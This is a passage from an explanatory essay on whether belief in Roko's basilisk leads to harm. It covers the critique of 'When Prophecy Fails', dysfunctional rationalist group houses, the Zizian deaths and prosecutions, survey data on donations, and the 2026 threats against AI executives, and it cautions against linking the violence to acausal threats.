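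Thomas Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, checked the story against the researchers' notes, including some that an archive had recently unsealed. He found that the group had been seeking converts for months. Charles Laughead, a physician and one of Martin's main followers, sent an announcement to editors and publishers in August 1954. A magazine printed it in September, although *When Prophecy Fails* states that apparently none of them did. The notes also describe members pressing five visiting teenagers to believe that they were among only 144,000 people who would be saved.

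After the predicted flood didn't come, the group stayed together for a few days and then dissolved. Martin told a UFO magazine in 1955 that she hadn't really expected the aliens to pick her up physically. None of the 24 volumes of her later teachings defends the prediction.

The observers had also shaped the events they were studying. Martin treated Riecken as a spiritual authority and called him Brother Henry. On the night of the expected rescue, he pressed members to admit that the prophecy had failed and then walked out. Laughead followed him, and Riecken asked for help with his doubts. Laughead replied that he himself had given up too much to stop believing. Riecken then went back inside and announced that his doubts were gone. Martin cheered up and wrote a message explaining that the group's goodness had averted the flood. Another observer made up psychic messages.

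Kelly lists later studies of an apocalyptic Pentecostal group, a Baha'i group and the Jehovah's Witnesses, in which a failed prediction did not lead to more recruiting and often reduced it. He also disputes the religion scholar J. Gordon Melton's argument in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation* that religious groups usually survive such failures. Of the five groups Melton cited as survivors, Kelly found that two had fallen apart at once and one had lost many members, and he could not verify the fate of another. Groups that survive are easier to find and study than groups that disappear, so well-known cases will make survival look more common than it is.

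The Debrief's *When Prophecy Fails* quotes the historian Aaron Gulyas, who found Kelly's case against the original research interesting but wanted more examples and evidence. Martin and Laughead kept believing in messages from aliens, even though they gave up the flood prediction. A failed date may therefore discredit a prediction and break up a group without changing the outlook behind them.

The criticism matters to rationalists because they have used the book to explain groups like their own. A LessWrong discussion, *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, points out that Yudkowsky relied on it in his essay "Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs". He proposed that when a belief is challenged, the doubters leave and the group becomes more extreme, even if no one changes their mind. If five members are 90% sure of something and five are 50% sure, the average is 70%, and it rises to 90% when the less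 confident half leaves. This may well happen in some groups, but Martin's is no longer a good example.

According to the same discussion, if Kelly is right, the three psychologists did roughly what they said believers do, making a dramatic prediction, seeing it fail, adjusting the evidence and then winning a great many converts.

A group devoted to the basilisk would never face a test like Martin's, because Roko's argument sets no date.

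### Which groups went wrong

The rationalist groups that turned out well had many of the same features as those that didn't, including shared housing, high stakes and members with personal difficulties. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he joined Benton House, the first rationalist group house. He told Brennan that he used to get himself out of bed by thinking that the future of the universe depended on his learning to program. He learned to program and recovered without getting into anything strange, and he now works as a programmer and donates to charity.

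Brennan noticed a difference in how people spent their days. Former residents of Benton House remembered learning to drive, getting a first programming job and once scrambling about 30 eggs in a wok. People from the groups that went wrong remembered tense ten-hour conversations about whether eating the last chip showed an intention to let down one's comrades. Within Leverage, too, people who worked on a cryptocurrency fared better than people who spent their days debugging each other. People who write software or run a business find out when they are mistaken, but in a conversation about hidden motives, almost any reply can count as further evidence of the motive.

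The Center for Applied Rationality also developed psychological techniques, but it mostly tested them on outside volunteers for about an hour at a time and dropped those that did not seem to help. Brennan thinks this is partly why the Center never came close to being as bad as Leverage, though Taylor describes the Center much more negatively.

Large stakes could make things worse in a group without such a check. Dill persuaded some followers that he was a genius who would achieve extraordinary things once he stopped being depressed. If that was true, almost any sacrifice to cure him was worth making. The reasoning is the same as in Pascal's mugging, where a big enough promise outweighs any ordinary sacrifice, except that Dill lived among the people making the sacrifices.

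Brennan based the comparison on ten interviews, often with people they knew personally, including former partners and the father of their child's best friend. These relationships probably got Brennan franker answers than an outside journalist would have had, but they may also have affected whom Brennan believed. Brennan also knew how each group had turned out before looking for differences between them. Endless conversations about feelings might cause a group to fall apart or be a response to it already falling apart.

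### Comparing rates

One of Brennan's interviewees suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than anyone else, but that their dysfunction is more interesting. A company would probably make national news if its staff accused each other of sending demons, but seldom does when a manager bullies them. Taylor likewise thinks that San Francisco's start-ups regularly produce cult-like groups, and that ordinary corporations can also do serious psychological damage. The Bay Area already had many groups preoccupied with the workings of the mind before the rationalists arrived. A historian whom Kelly cites says that small groups of UFO enthusiasts formed and broke up all the time in the 1950s.

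The community's openness to criticism also counts against the idea that it is one large high-demand group. Taylor published her accusations on the forum most closely associated with the people she was accusing, and they were well received at first. Brennan describes Yudkowsky as surrounding himself with people who disagree with him and having little interest in running a cult. Most members also never join any of the small groups. The 2016 survey alone reached more than 3,000 people, while Brennan counted only about six groups.

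But criticism on a public forum may not help someone inside a closed house. Curzi and Taylor published their accounts years after the events, and both wrote that fear of the response had kept them quiet. Taylor worried about being called crazy, and Curzi needed years to trust her own judgement again.

The community may also attract people who were already in difficulty. Brennan reports that most members of the groups that went wrong were in precarious positions: some were mentally ill or had survived abuse, and others could barely pay for somewhere to sleep. Transgender people, whose families often cut them off, were particularly likely to be members. People in precarious positions may be more inclined to join a group that offers housing and a purpose, and they are less able to leave one that mistreats them. If they would have joined some other high-demand group anyway, the rationalist community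 affected which strange beliefs they adopted but not whether they adopted any.

To make a fair comparison, researchers would have to define a high-demand group before they began counting. They would then look equally hard for such groups among rationalists and in other circles of similar age and education, such as start-up employees, political activists and people who go on meditation retreats. They would need to know how many people belonged to each circle and for how long, because six groups among 3,000 people would be a much higher rate than six among 100,000. They would also have to record people's mental health, income and housing when they joined. If newcomers with similar problems ended up in high-demand groups more often as rationalists than as activists or meditators, the community would be adding to the risk. If rationalists ended up in such groups more often overall, but not when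 compared with newcomers who had similar problems, the community would mainly be attracting people already at risk.

Nobody appears to have made this comparison. Brennan did not set out to calculate a rate, and no published count covers all the small groups that rationalists have formed, including the ones that ended quietly. The 2016 survey asked about acceptance of the basilisk, but no published breakdown separates respondents who lived or worked with other rationalists from those who did not. Finding out whether people in such groups are more likely to accept the basilisk would require a further study.

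## What part did the idea play in the Zizian case?

Reporters have linked a small group from the edge of the rationalist community to six deaths since 2022, and some have called it a Roko's basilisk cult. Its best-known member, Ziz LaSota, wrote that she had come to believe future AIs would torture her, but the threat she described was almost the reverse of Roko's. No published evidence shows that fear of such a threat led anyone to kill. Prosecutors have not charged LaSota with any of the deaths, and published reports record no convictions for them.

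### LaSota and her friends

Outsiders call the group the Zizians. The name comes from an anonymous critic's website that warned possible recruits about LaSota. The site is now archived as *The Zizians*, by Apollo Mojave. According to the San Mateo Daily Journal, LaSota's lawyers wrote that she rejects the name and disputes that the group is a cult.

The fullest account of the group's origins is a New York Times article by Beam (2025), *She Wanted to Save the World From A.I. Then She Started Killing*, though its headline goes beyond the charges against LaSota. LaSota grew up in Alaska, studied computer science and read about the dangers of AI on LessWrong. In 2016 she moved to the San Francisco Bay Area, hoping to work at a start-up and give part of her income to charity, but she struggled to keep a job. In 2017 she began recruiting people to live together on boats, including a tugboat they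 brought from Alaska. This "Rationalist Fleet" was meant to spare them rent and bring together people who wanted to save the world. Most of her circle were transgender or nonbinary, and several had worked or interned at places such as Google and NASA.

WHYY's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* (2026), an Associated Press overview, says only that members "appear to share" radical beliefs about veganism, animal rights, gender identity and AI. According to Barmann's *One of the Zizian Cult Members Has Now Been Charged* (2026), the group expected AI to take control of the Earth and thought humans should therefore set an example in how they treated innocent animals. LaSota also believed that transgender women had special intellectual and moral gifts. Ozy Brennan told Beam that the group thought they were particularly good at AI safety research.

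The break with other rationalists became public in November 2019. LaSota and several others, in masks and robes, disrupted an event held by the Center for Applied Rationality and handed out leaflets accusing it and a sister organisation of betrayal. Police arrested the protesters after someone wrongly reported that they had a gun. LessWrong barred LaSota, and some organisers hired security guards to keep the group away. By early 2020 LaSota and a few others were living in trucks on a lot in Vallejo, California. In August 2022 LaSota's sister reported that LaSota had fallen from a boat and disappeared. Authorities say LaSota faked her death to avoid the charges from the protest.

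### LaSota's version of the threat

Beam reports that LaSota could not stop thinking about Roko's basilisk. She wrote on her blog that she had come to believe that if she kept trying to save the world, "a coalition of all unfriendly A.I.s" would torture her for as long as the universe lasted.

Roko's AI was on humanity's side and punished people who knew about it but gave too little, so giving in to its threat would mean giving more money to the people building a good AI. To give in to the threat LaSota described, she would have to stop helping those people, because her AIs were humanity's enemies and would punish her for helping.

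LaSota had therefore imagined something close to the rival AI that critics use against Roko's argument. The critics see the rival's threat as a reason to dismiss both threats, but LaSota seems to have taken it seriously.

Her version avoids Yudkowsky's objection that a benevolent AI would not torture anyone, because her AIs are hostile. They would also have a reason to frighten her, because a friendly AI built first might prevent any of them from existing. But her version requires a coalition of many AIs, most of which will never exist, to agree on a policy without meeting. The objections about wasted resources and about predicting a superintelligence also apply to it as much as to Roko's.

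The sentence is one of the few known statements in which a named person says they accepted an acausal threat, rather than only worried about one. But it describes a belief LaSota had reached in the past, and does not show that she still held it during the years of the killings or that she obeyed the threat. Obeying it would have meant giving up trying to save the world, but she recruited other people to join her.

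Anna Salamon, the director of the Center for Applied Rationality, met LaSota at an AI safety workshop in 2016. She told Beam that LaSota agonised on long walks over whether her efforts to stop a dangerous AI would help or backfire. This fits the fear on the blog, but people who work on AI safety also worry about backfiring for ordinary reasons, such as that their work might speed up the technology they want to control.

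Press coverage has blurred the difference between the two threats. Futurism called the group a "Roko's Basilisk" murder cult in one headline and said in its introduction to another article that the group had hoped to usher in a murderous AI. By contrast, *Meet the AI doomsday death cult connected to a cross-country killing spree* (Cathell, 2026) said the group shared a single mission, "thwarting the rise of artificial intelligence". Cathell's description is closer to LaSota's own words, but neither description explains why anyone would kill a landlord.

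### The six deaths

Two of the six people who died were members of the group, and neither was killed by another member. Prosecutors say the landlord Curtis Lind shot one of them while defending himself, and a border agent shot the other.

| Date | Who died | Whom prosecutors have charged |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Emma Borhanian, a member | Suri Dao and Somni Leatham, over the attack on Lind during which she died |
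| 31 December 2022 | Richard and Rita Zajko | Michelle Zajko, their daughter |
| 17 January 2025 | Curtis Lind, the group's former landlord | Maximilian Snyder |
| 20 January 2025 | David Maland, a border agent | Teresa Youngblut |
| 20 January 2025 | Ophelia Bauckholt, a member | Nobody, as far as reports show |

**The attack in Vallejo.** The group rented from Lind, who was about 80, and had agreed to pay him $2,000 a month. It stopped paying when California suspended evictions during the Covid-19 pandemic. If it paid nothing between spring 2020 and November 2022, it owed him about $60,000. Once the suspension ended, he arranged for the sheriff to evict the group.

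In Lind's account, one of them asked him to look at a leaking outdoor tap. He bent down, blacked out, and woke covered in stab wounds, with a sword through his chest and three people with knives standing over him. Prosecutors say Lind then shot two of them, and Borhanian died. Lind lost an eye. Dao's lawyer says Dao is not guilty. By February 2026, the court had suspended proceedings for hearings on competency, meaning a defendant's ability to understand the case and help with the defence.

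The approaching eviction is enough to explain a quarrel with Lind, but not such extreme violence. No report connects him with AI research or suggests that the attackers thought a future AI wanted him dead. Jessica Taylor, who had been friendly with some members of the group, told Beam that by then it just seemed like "a violent homicidal gang".

Someone shot Richard and Rita Zajko dead in their Pennsylvania home on their daughter Michelle's 30th birthday. Prosecutors charged nobody for three and a half years. On 24 June 2026, they charged Michelle with murder, burglary and conspiracy. District Attorney Tanner Rouse said his office could now say "beyond any doubt" that she was at least partly responsible and had not acted alone. According to Barmann, there was still no "smoking gun".

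The known evidence is suggestive but circumstantial. Zajko owned a handgun whose bullets were the same make and type as the shells found near the bodies. Other people can buy the same ammunition, so this is weaker evidence than a match to her particular gun. A neighbour's doorbell camera recorded a car arriving, a voice shouting "Mom!" and another exclaiming "Oh my God!" The prosecutor says at least two people then entered the house, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026).

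Zajko denies any involvement. Her court filings suggest that her father might have killed her mother and then himself, which would be hard to reconcile with the prosecutor's account of people arriving at the house.

Reporters and prosecutors have mentioned only personal motives. Zajko had been estranged from her parents for about a year and written on a blog about "abuse" by them. According to court records, she might also inherit their estate. A few hours before the shooting, her mother sent a text apologising for the rift and received no answer. Nobody has reported that her parents had anything to do with AI.

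Curtis Lind survived the first attack and became the main witness against Dao and Leatham. In January 2025, the day after the local district attorney identified him as the only eyewitness, someone stabbed him to death. Prosecutors accuse Snyder, a programmer then aged 22, of killing him to stop him from testifying. Lind's testimony mattered a great deal because a second witness had seen only the aftermath of the 2022 attack and, according to Barmann, reportedly gave patchy sworn testimony. If prosecutors are right, Snyder killed Lind to protect allies in court, a motive that doesn't require any belief about future AI.

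Three days later, border agents stopped a car that Youngblut was driving in Vermont, near the Canadian border. Officers had been following Youngblut and Bauckholt for days, after a hotel employee saw them in black tactical clothing and noticed that Youngblut had a gun. According to an FBI affidavit, Youngblut got out and began shooting while Bauckholt reached for a gun. Agents fired back. Bauckholt and Agent Maland died, and Youngblut was wounded.

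Youngblut has pleaded not guilty to murder and could face the death penalty. Elder-Connors (2026) reported in *New court filing raises questions about lead-up to fatal shooting* that, according to the defence, agents were trying to detain Youngblut and Bauckholt for "alien smuggling" although they knew that Bauckholt, a German citizen, had a valid visa. Keays (2026) reported in *‘Substantial concerns’* that Youngblut's lawyer also sees reasons to doubt that the officers' accounts are accurate and frank.

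The defence has seen little of the government's evidence. Its lawyer said he had been waiting for it for 18 months and feared that officers might delete material from their personal phones (Vermont Business Magazine, *Defense seeks court order directing preservation of evidence*, 2026). On 28 September 2026 the court held its first hearing in over a year. The judge said she would start supervising the sharing of evidence, and set another hearing for 23 November (Keays, *‘If you can't do it, I'll do it’*, 2026).

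If the affidavit is right, the shooting began during a traffic stop that Youngblut and Bauckholt had not arranged. They may have feared arrest or been determined not to submit to it, but neither motive depends on the basilisk. The judge has noted that the evidence will include material about other people under investigation in several places. If that material includes private messages or diaries, they could change this assessment, because most of what the public knows about the group's ideas comes from old blogs and outsiders.

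### Where the other cases stand

LaSota, Zajko and a third member, Daniel Blank, have been in custody since 16 February 2025, when police in Maryland arrested them after a landowner reported finding them in box trucks on his property. All three faced state charges of trespassing and illegal possession of guns and drugs. The trial was due to begin in February 2026, but the court postponed it until June after Zajko dismissed her lawyer. Federal prosecutors accuse Zajko of lying when she bought the gun that killed Maland. Blank is not charged with any of the deaths, and his lawyer argues that being with the others is not a reason to hold him.

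LaSota faces a charge in Pennsylvania of obstructing the investigation into the Zajkos' deaths, and a federal charge in Maryland of having guns while a fugitive. The federal charge carries at most 15 years in prison, according to the Washington Examiner's *Attorney for ‘Zizian’ ringleader accuses DOJ of misgendering client*. Prosecutors have suggested that she was the force behind the violence, but they have not tried to prove this in court. Her Pennsylvania lawyer calls her "wholly and unequivocally innocent" of the charges there.

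In March 2026 LaSota's lawyer in her federal case told the judge that she might be unable to understand the proceedings. As examples, he said that she had equated being a fugitive with being transgender and had accused a judge of belonging to an organised crime ring (CP24, 2026). LaSota said that she wanted to represent herself. The judge ordered a psychiatric evaluation, according to The Banner, a Baltimore news site. *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (Fenton, 2026) reported on 12 November that she would represent herself. American courts allow this only when a defendant is competent to stand trial, so the judge presumably found her competent.

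### What the accused people say

In their public statements, LaSota and Zajko talk about persecution by the state, not punishment by an AI. At her first federal hearing, LaSota called the case part of a "genocide" against transgender people, The Banner reported. On her way into court in January 2026, she accused prosecutors of pressing the three defendants to commit perjury by accepting plea deals, according to WTOP's *Judge allows members of Zizians group to work together on defense* (2026).

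In her April 2025 "Open Letter to the World", Zajko wrote that newspapers were "flagrantly lying" about her friends, whom they described as "Satan's lapdogs", and that the truth would make much more sense. At a hearing that July, she said, "My friends and I are being held captive here" (VTDigger, 2025). In later handwritten filings, she claimed that the authorities had arrested the three in Maryland to stop them from clearing Youngblut, and she called Maland's colleague a murderer.

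LaSota's old blog is the only known first-hand evidence that anyone in the group feared acausal punishment. Nothing comparable has appeared from Dao, Leatham, Snyder, Youngblut or Zajko, the people prosecutors accuse of violence. Their silence about the basilisk proves little, because people awaiting trial have good reasons not to discuss their motives.

### Never backing down

LaSota's ideas about decision theory may have mattered more than her fear of torture. Beam writes that she became obsessed with an obscure rationalist theory, which she took to mean that you should never back down from a confrontation. Mojave's critique of her philosophy begins with functional decision theory, the successor to timeless decision theory, and covers the basilisk in a separate section.

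Refusing to give in is a standard answer to acausal blackmail, so someone terrified of a coalition of AIs might find relief in a rule of never yielding to threats, and then apply it to landlords and police officers. This is the most plausible way the basilisk could have contributed to the violence, but it is speculative. LaSota could have adopted the rule for other reasons, and nobody has shown that the people accused of the attacks were following it.

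The rule is a misreading of functional decision theory in any case. Refusal works in Yudkowsky and Soares's example because the blackmailer loses money by carrying out her threat and can foresee that the victim won't pay. Lind, by contrast, would get his land back by evicting tenants who owed him rent, so he had reason to evict them however stubborn they were. Border agents at a roadside also couldn't be expected to predict that a driver would fight to the death and let her go for that reason. The theory has no general rule that one should resist people who will not be deterred.

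### Other explanations

Moral absolutism about animals could have made violence seem acceptable, because a person who regards nearly everyone as complicit in a vast crime may see less wrong in hurting them. LaSota's blog listed kinds of people who should be "airlocked", a video-game term for killing, and Beam found that she wrote about violence more often and more favourably as the group became isolated. But most people eat meat, so absolutism about animals cannot explain why these particular people died, and no prosecutor is reported to have said that any attacker chose a victim because of it.

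The group's isolation and its experiments on the mind could have made every other risk worse. LaSota promoted a sleep-deprivation technique that supposedly revealed how good a person was, and prolonged sleep loss can damage judgement. Members also tried to put one half of the brain to sleep at a time. From the New World, a newsletter, repeats an allegation that LaSota encouraged a vulnerable friend to adopt a new name, Maia, for one half of her mind, and that the friend had a breakdown and later died by suicide. The account is second-hand, and suicide rarely has a single cause. These practices might explain why people accepted extreme ideas or followed a leader, but they don't explain which ideas people then acted on.

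The group also became more isolated with each clash. Other rationalists shut it out after the 2019 protest, and after the first deaths its members were avoiding the police too. According to Barmann, Bauckholt, who had earned a large sum as a trader in New York, cut ties with friends around the summer of 2023. Bauckholt and Zajko helped support the group, and Bauckholt apparently paid the rent on two homes it used in North Carolina in 2024. By then anyone who left would have lost their home and companions, and might have faced questions about several killings.

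Mental illness is harder to assess from a distance. Lawyers or judges have raised the question of competency for both LaSota and Dao, but competency concerns whether a defendant can take part in a trial now, not their state of mind in 2022 or 2025. A year or more in jail can also worsen a person's mental health. LaSota's strange remarks in court are not evidence about the mental health of Snyder or Youngblut.

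Beam concludes that the killings seemed to come less from ideology than from "a mix of revenge and mental health problems". The details of the cases support the claim that ideology mattered less better than they support the explanation Beam offers instead. Each alleged attack has a more immediate explanation than ideology: a debt, a family estrangement, a dangerous witness or an imminent arrest. One alleged attack also created a motive for another, since Lind could have testified against members of the group only because some of them had allegedly tried to kill him.

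### How much the ideas mattered

Ordinary disputes do not fully explain the violence, because tenants who face eviction seldom attack their landlord with a sword. Salamon explained it in terms of status, telling Beam that LaSota and her friends had come to the Bay Area hoping to be "main characters" in the story of saving the world, found that they were not, and decided to be main characters anyway. This would help to explain why they treated a rent dispute as a battle. It is Salamon's impression, and the group had denounced the organisation she heads. But she also criticised her own side, saying that the belief that AI will bring either utopia or death to everybody is "already a chunk of the way toward doomsday cult dynamics".

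Yudkowsky put more of the blame on individuals. He thought early rationalists tolerated strange people, some of whom "turned out to be genuinely crazy" in a way that spread to susceptible people. The rationalist blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly called LaSota a dangerous person who had latched on to the movement. He put the odds that she would be leading a different cult if she had never found the movement at about 55%. That is only a guess, and it leaves a 45% chance that she would not be leading a cult without rationalist ideas or the people who shared them.

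Even on that estimate, the basilisk was one of many ideas that LaSota found in the movement. She also became convinced there that the world was in danger, adopted a decision theory that she misunderstood, and made most of her friends.

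## How dangerous are believers in general?

The Zizian case is a poor guide to believers in general. Reporters took an interest in LaSota's blog because people around her had died, but nobody has a reason to investigate someone who accepts an acausal threat and lives quietly. Most of the people who called the basilisk argument correct in the 2016 survey presumably live quietly, though the survey was anonymous and nobody followed up with them.

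Belief in Roko's basilisk or a similar threat could do harm in four ways. Believers might suffer lasting distress or hurt themselves. They might give money or labor out of fear, or someone might use the idea to control them. They might also attack other people. Among people who know the argument, only the distress is well documented.

### Distress and self-harm

The survey found a small number of people who had worried for a day or more, including six who had worried for nine months or longer. It measured how long people worried but not how severely, so someone who felt uneasy about the basilisk now and then for a year counts as a worse case than someone who could not sleep or work for a week.

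No published evidence shows that fear of the basilisk caused anyone to harm themselves. In the closest report, Jessica Taylor mentions a LessWrong user who wrote about the argument some months before dying by suicide, but the timing alone doesn't show that the two were connected. Still, a severe obsession can endanger the person who has it, whatever it is about. Someone in that state needs treatment for the obsession more than they need another argument against the basilisk.

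### Money given out of fear

Roko's argument implies that people should give all their disposable income to the cause, so believers who obeyed the threat would make large donations. People who called the argument correct in 2016 were about twice as likely as other respondents to have donated to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and their typical gift was larger. But their gifts totaled only $6,601, about 5% of all the donations that respondents reported, and believers also made up about 5% of the people who gave an opinion on the argument.

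The 75 believers gave $6,601, or $88 each. If that was exactly 5% of the total, the other 1,394 people gave about $125,400, or $90 each. A few very large gifts from people who rejected the argument would explain why believers gave more often, and typically gave more, but did not give more on average.

The doubling may also depend on very few people. If 10% of the other respondents had donated, for example, the same rate among the 75 believers would mean seven or eight donors, and twice that rate would mean 15. The survey's analyst warned that one dishonest answer could ruin the totals. Someone who wanted to embarrass the institute could have claimed to accept the basilisk and to have given $50,000, which is plausible enough to escape notice. Evidently none of the 75 told a lie that large, but a few smaller lies would distort the comparison.

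Even if every answer was honest, the figures do not show that fear caused the giving. People who expect a superintelligence soon are more likely both to support an institute that works on the problem and to find Roko's premises plausible. The published results don't show whether believers first donated before or after they heard the argument. Some may have hoped for a reward instead, since Roko reportedly came to think that people could trade with a future AI for benefits as well as to avoid punishment. Also, $88 is far less than most people's disposable income.

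A better survey would ask donors why they gave and who else they gave to. Someone obeying Roko's threat should prefer to fund the people building the AI rather than campaigners who want to delay it, while someone worried about AI in general might fund either.

### Building AI out of fear

A more serious possibility is that fear of punishment might lead people to build the AI they fear. No documented case is known. Roko claimed to be following the lottery plan, which requires little more than buying a ticket and making a resolution. Anthony Levandowski's church proposed to keep a record of who had helped the machines, but nothing suggests that he founded it to escape torture.

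There are no known cases of engineers joining an AI company out of fear of a future AI, but this is only weak evidence that none have, because such people would be hard to recognise. AI companies pay well and the work is interesting, so an engineer who joined out of fear would look much like their colleagues. They might also be too embarrassed to explain why they joined.

Some people help to develop AI while believing that it could be catastrophic. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in September that the head of alignment science at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, put the odds of AI killing humanity in the next decade at over 10%. He still works there. But fear of extinction gives nobody a selfish reason to help, because extinction would kill an AI's builders too. Roko's threat can give people such a reason only if the AI would spare those who help.

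### Using the idea to control people

In the 2016 survey, 583 of the 1,509 people who answered the question on danger (39%) thought that basilisk-like arguments were socially dangerous, though 253 of them meant only that such arguments made everybody involved look foolish. The other 330 chose answers that covered dangers such as a cult using the idea. No published account describes a cult leader using it. Leaders of the high-demand groups that rationalists formed had simpler means of control, such as housing, jobs and friendship. A leader who relied on the basilisk would first have to persuade followers of several premises that most people who study the argument reject.

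The usual accusation is that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute profited from the fear, since people who had worried about the basilisk donated to it more often. The institute could in principle gain from this even if it never mentioned the basilisk and no donor accepted the argument. But the analyst thought it had lost more from damage to its cause than it could have gained.

The institute also had a reason not to raise money this way. According to the decision theories it was studying, an AI has a motive to make acausal threats only if people give in to them. Encouraging donors to give in would therefore help create the danger the institute existed to prevent. The analyst challenged anyone who still believed the accusation to produce hard evidence.

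Someone who used the basilisk to frighten a partner or friend would leave less of a trace than a charity would. Such cases may exist unreported, since they might never appear in a survey or a newspaper.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

The reports linking the Zizians to six deaths do not show that an acausal threat was a motive in any of them. Threats and attacks against AI companies in 2026 provide separate evidence about motive, because some of the people involved wrote about AI.

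The most serious incident took place in San Francisco on 10 April 2026. The fullest account is an FBI agent's sworn statement in *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026). According to the statement, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a lit Molotov cocktail at about 3:37 a.m. at two neighbouring houses that belonged to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. The top of a driveway gate caught fire, and nobody was hurt. At about 5 a.m. Moreno-Gama arrived at OpenAI's headquarters, hit the glass doors with a chair and, according to security staff, said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him with more incendiary devices and a jug of kerosene.

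He was also carrying a document in three parts. In the first, "Your Last Warning", he wrote that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and listed names and addresses of AI executives and investors. He added that if he was going to advocate killing, he "must lead by example". The second part was about "our impending extinction". In the third, a letter to Altman, Moreno-Gama wrote that if Altman survived, he would take it as "a sign from the divine" that Altman should redeem himself.

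This is good evidence that Moreno-Gama feared human extinction. Fortune (2026) reported that he had also predicted it in a Substack newsletter that authorities believe is his. The religious phrase in the letter is about Altman's survival, and Villalobos does not mention any fear that an AI would punish people for failing to help it.

Federal prosecutors charged him with trying to destroy property with explosives and with possessing an unregistered firearm, a term that covers firebombs in American law. The first charge carries five to 20 years in prison and the second up to 10, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026). The office said it would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that he meant to change public policy or coerce officials. Local News Matters reported that he also faces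 state charges, including two counts of attempted murder.

Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges in May. According to the Associated Press (2026), his lawyer said Moreno-Gama had publicly advocated peaceful measures against the dangers of AI, and attributed his actions to "a mental health crisis and not any desire to harm". The district attorney called the attack targeted. At a hearing on 8 July, the defence said he had been suffering from acute psychosis and was now receiving treatment (ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026)). The two explanations are compatible, since he could have chosen Altman because of his views on AI and acted on them because he was ill.

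### Other threats

Two days after the firebombing, police arrested two people suspected of firing shots from a car outside Altman's home. According to Fortune, it was unclear whether they had targeted him. Authorities released both within days without charging them and said they would keep investigating.

*The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) describes police records of several threats against staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. On 15 April, a man followed an employee into Anthropic's lobby carrying an envelope with an executive's name on it. He told a guard that the executive was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone. He may have been making a threat or sincerely trying to warn of one, and the police didn't arrest him. The same month, another man allegedly threatened to skin the children of Anthropic's employees. He called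 this "punishment", but it was one that he, rather than a future AI, would inflict for a theft he accused the company of committing.

In November 2026 a man in South Korea told Claude that he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters in California. AFP's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026) reported that he was apparently joking after becoming frustrated with the chatbot's answers. Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* (2026) reported that Anthropic had passed his messages and details to the FBI and that the police found no dangerous materials in his home.

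| Incident in 2026 | What the person is shown to have believed |
|---|---|
| Firebomb at Altman's home, 10 April | That AI would cause human extinction |
| Alleged shots outside Altman's home, 12 April | Unclear |
| Man with an envelope at Anthropic, 15 April | That someone was going to kill an executive, if he was sincere |
| Threat against employees' children, April | That Anthropic had committed a theft |
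| Threat typed to Claude, November | Unclear, and apparently a joke |

Fear of an acausal threat appears nowhere in the table. The cases come from police records and the press, which could have missed a fear that someone kept private. But the one suspect known to have explained himself at length wrote about extinction.

People can also be angry with AI companies for many reasons unrelated to either fear. The Week's *AI* describes communities that oppose data centres because of their water use and effect on utility bills. Opponents have stopped or delayed $64 billion worth of data centres in two years. A threat against an AI company therefore does not by itself show that the person making it expects extinction.

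### Extinction and punishment call for different actions

A person who expects AI to kill everyone has a reason to want its development stopped, whereas someone who gives in to Roko's threat has a reason to speed it up. If Moreno-Gama had accepted Roko's argument, an attack on a leading AI developer would have been one of the worst things he could do for his own safety, because it might have delayed the AI and given it a particular reason to punish him.

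Someone who believes in the threat but refuses to give in might want to sabotage the AI's development, since an AI that nobody ever builds can't torture anyone. In LaSota's version, hostile AIs punish people for helping humanity, so the way to avoid punishment is to do nothing at all. Knowing that someone believes in an acausal threat is therefore not enough to predict even whether they would help or oppose the AI.

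None of these fears implies violence by itself. Somebody who wants AI stopped can vote, protest or lobby for a law. A believer who acted on Roko's argument would give away money without hurting anyone. To become violent, a person also has to believe that violence would work and is justified, and be willing and able to commit it.

### Opinion and action

Research on political violence has found a similar gap between belief and behaviour. In *Understanding Political Radicalization* (2017), the psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko argue that radical opinion and radical action need separate explanations, and picture each as a pyramid.

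The opinion pyramid rises from people who do not care about a cause, through sympathisers and people who think violence for the cause is justified, to people who feel a personal moral duty to commit it. The action pyramid rises from people who do nothing, through legal activists and people who break the law for the cause, to terrorists. Each level is smaller than the one below. People can skip levels, and someone high in one pyramid can be at the bottom of the other.

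Most people with radical opinions never do anything violent, and some people join violent groups before they hold radical opinions. They may want revenge for a personal injury, follow a friend or lover, or seek excitement and status. Others have lost a job or a home and with it the ties that kept them out of trouble. The known and alleged motives in the Zizian case, such as a debt and a dangerous witness, fit this account better than one based on decision theory.

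Someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone may only be a sympathiser. In early September 2026, according to Axios, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". The head of alignment science agreed that AI could kill humanity, but stayed. Their fears were similar, and neither decision was violent.

Moreno-Gama's document belongs near the top of the opinion pyramid because he wrote about killing and about his own duty to set an example. Gizmodo noted that he had also written online about "Luigi'ing some tech CEOs", a reference to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors accuse of murdering the head of a health insurer. A statement like that is a more useful warning than a prediction of extinction, though many people who make violent remarks online never act on them either.

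Attackers who act alone present a further difficulty because no group draws them in. McCauley and Moskalenko compared earlier studies of assassins and school attackers, and found that grievances, depression, personal crises and experience with weapons were common in both, but millions of harmless people have several of these too. Psychosis may have contributed to the attack on Altman's home, if the defence is right, but most people with psychosis never attack anyone.

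### How many harmless people a screen would flag

Even an accurate test for dangerous believers would mostly flag harmless ones, because dangerous believers are rare. Suppose 100,000 people hold some frightening belief about AI and 10 of them will attempt violence. Both numbers are invented, since nobody knows the real ones.

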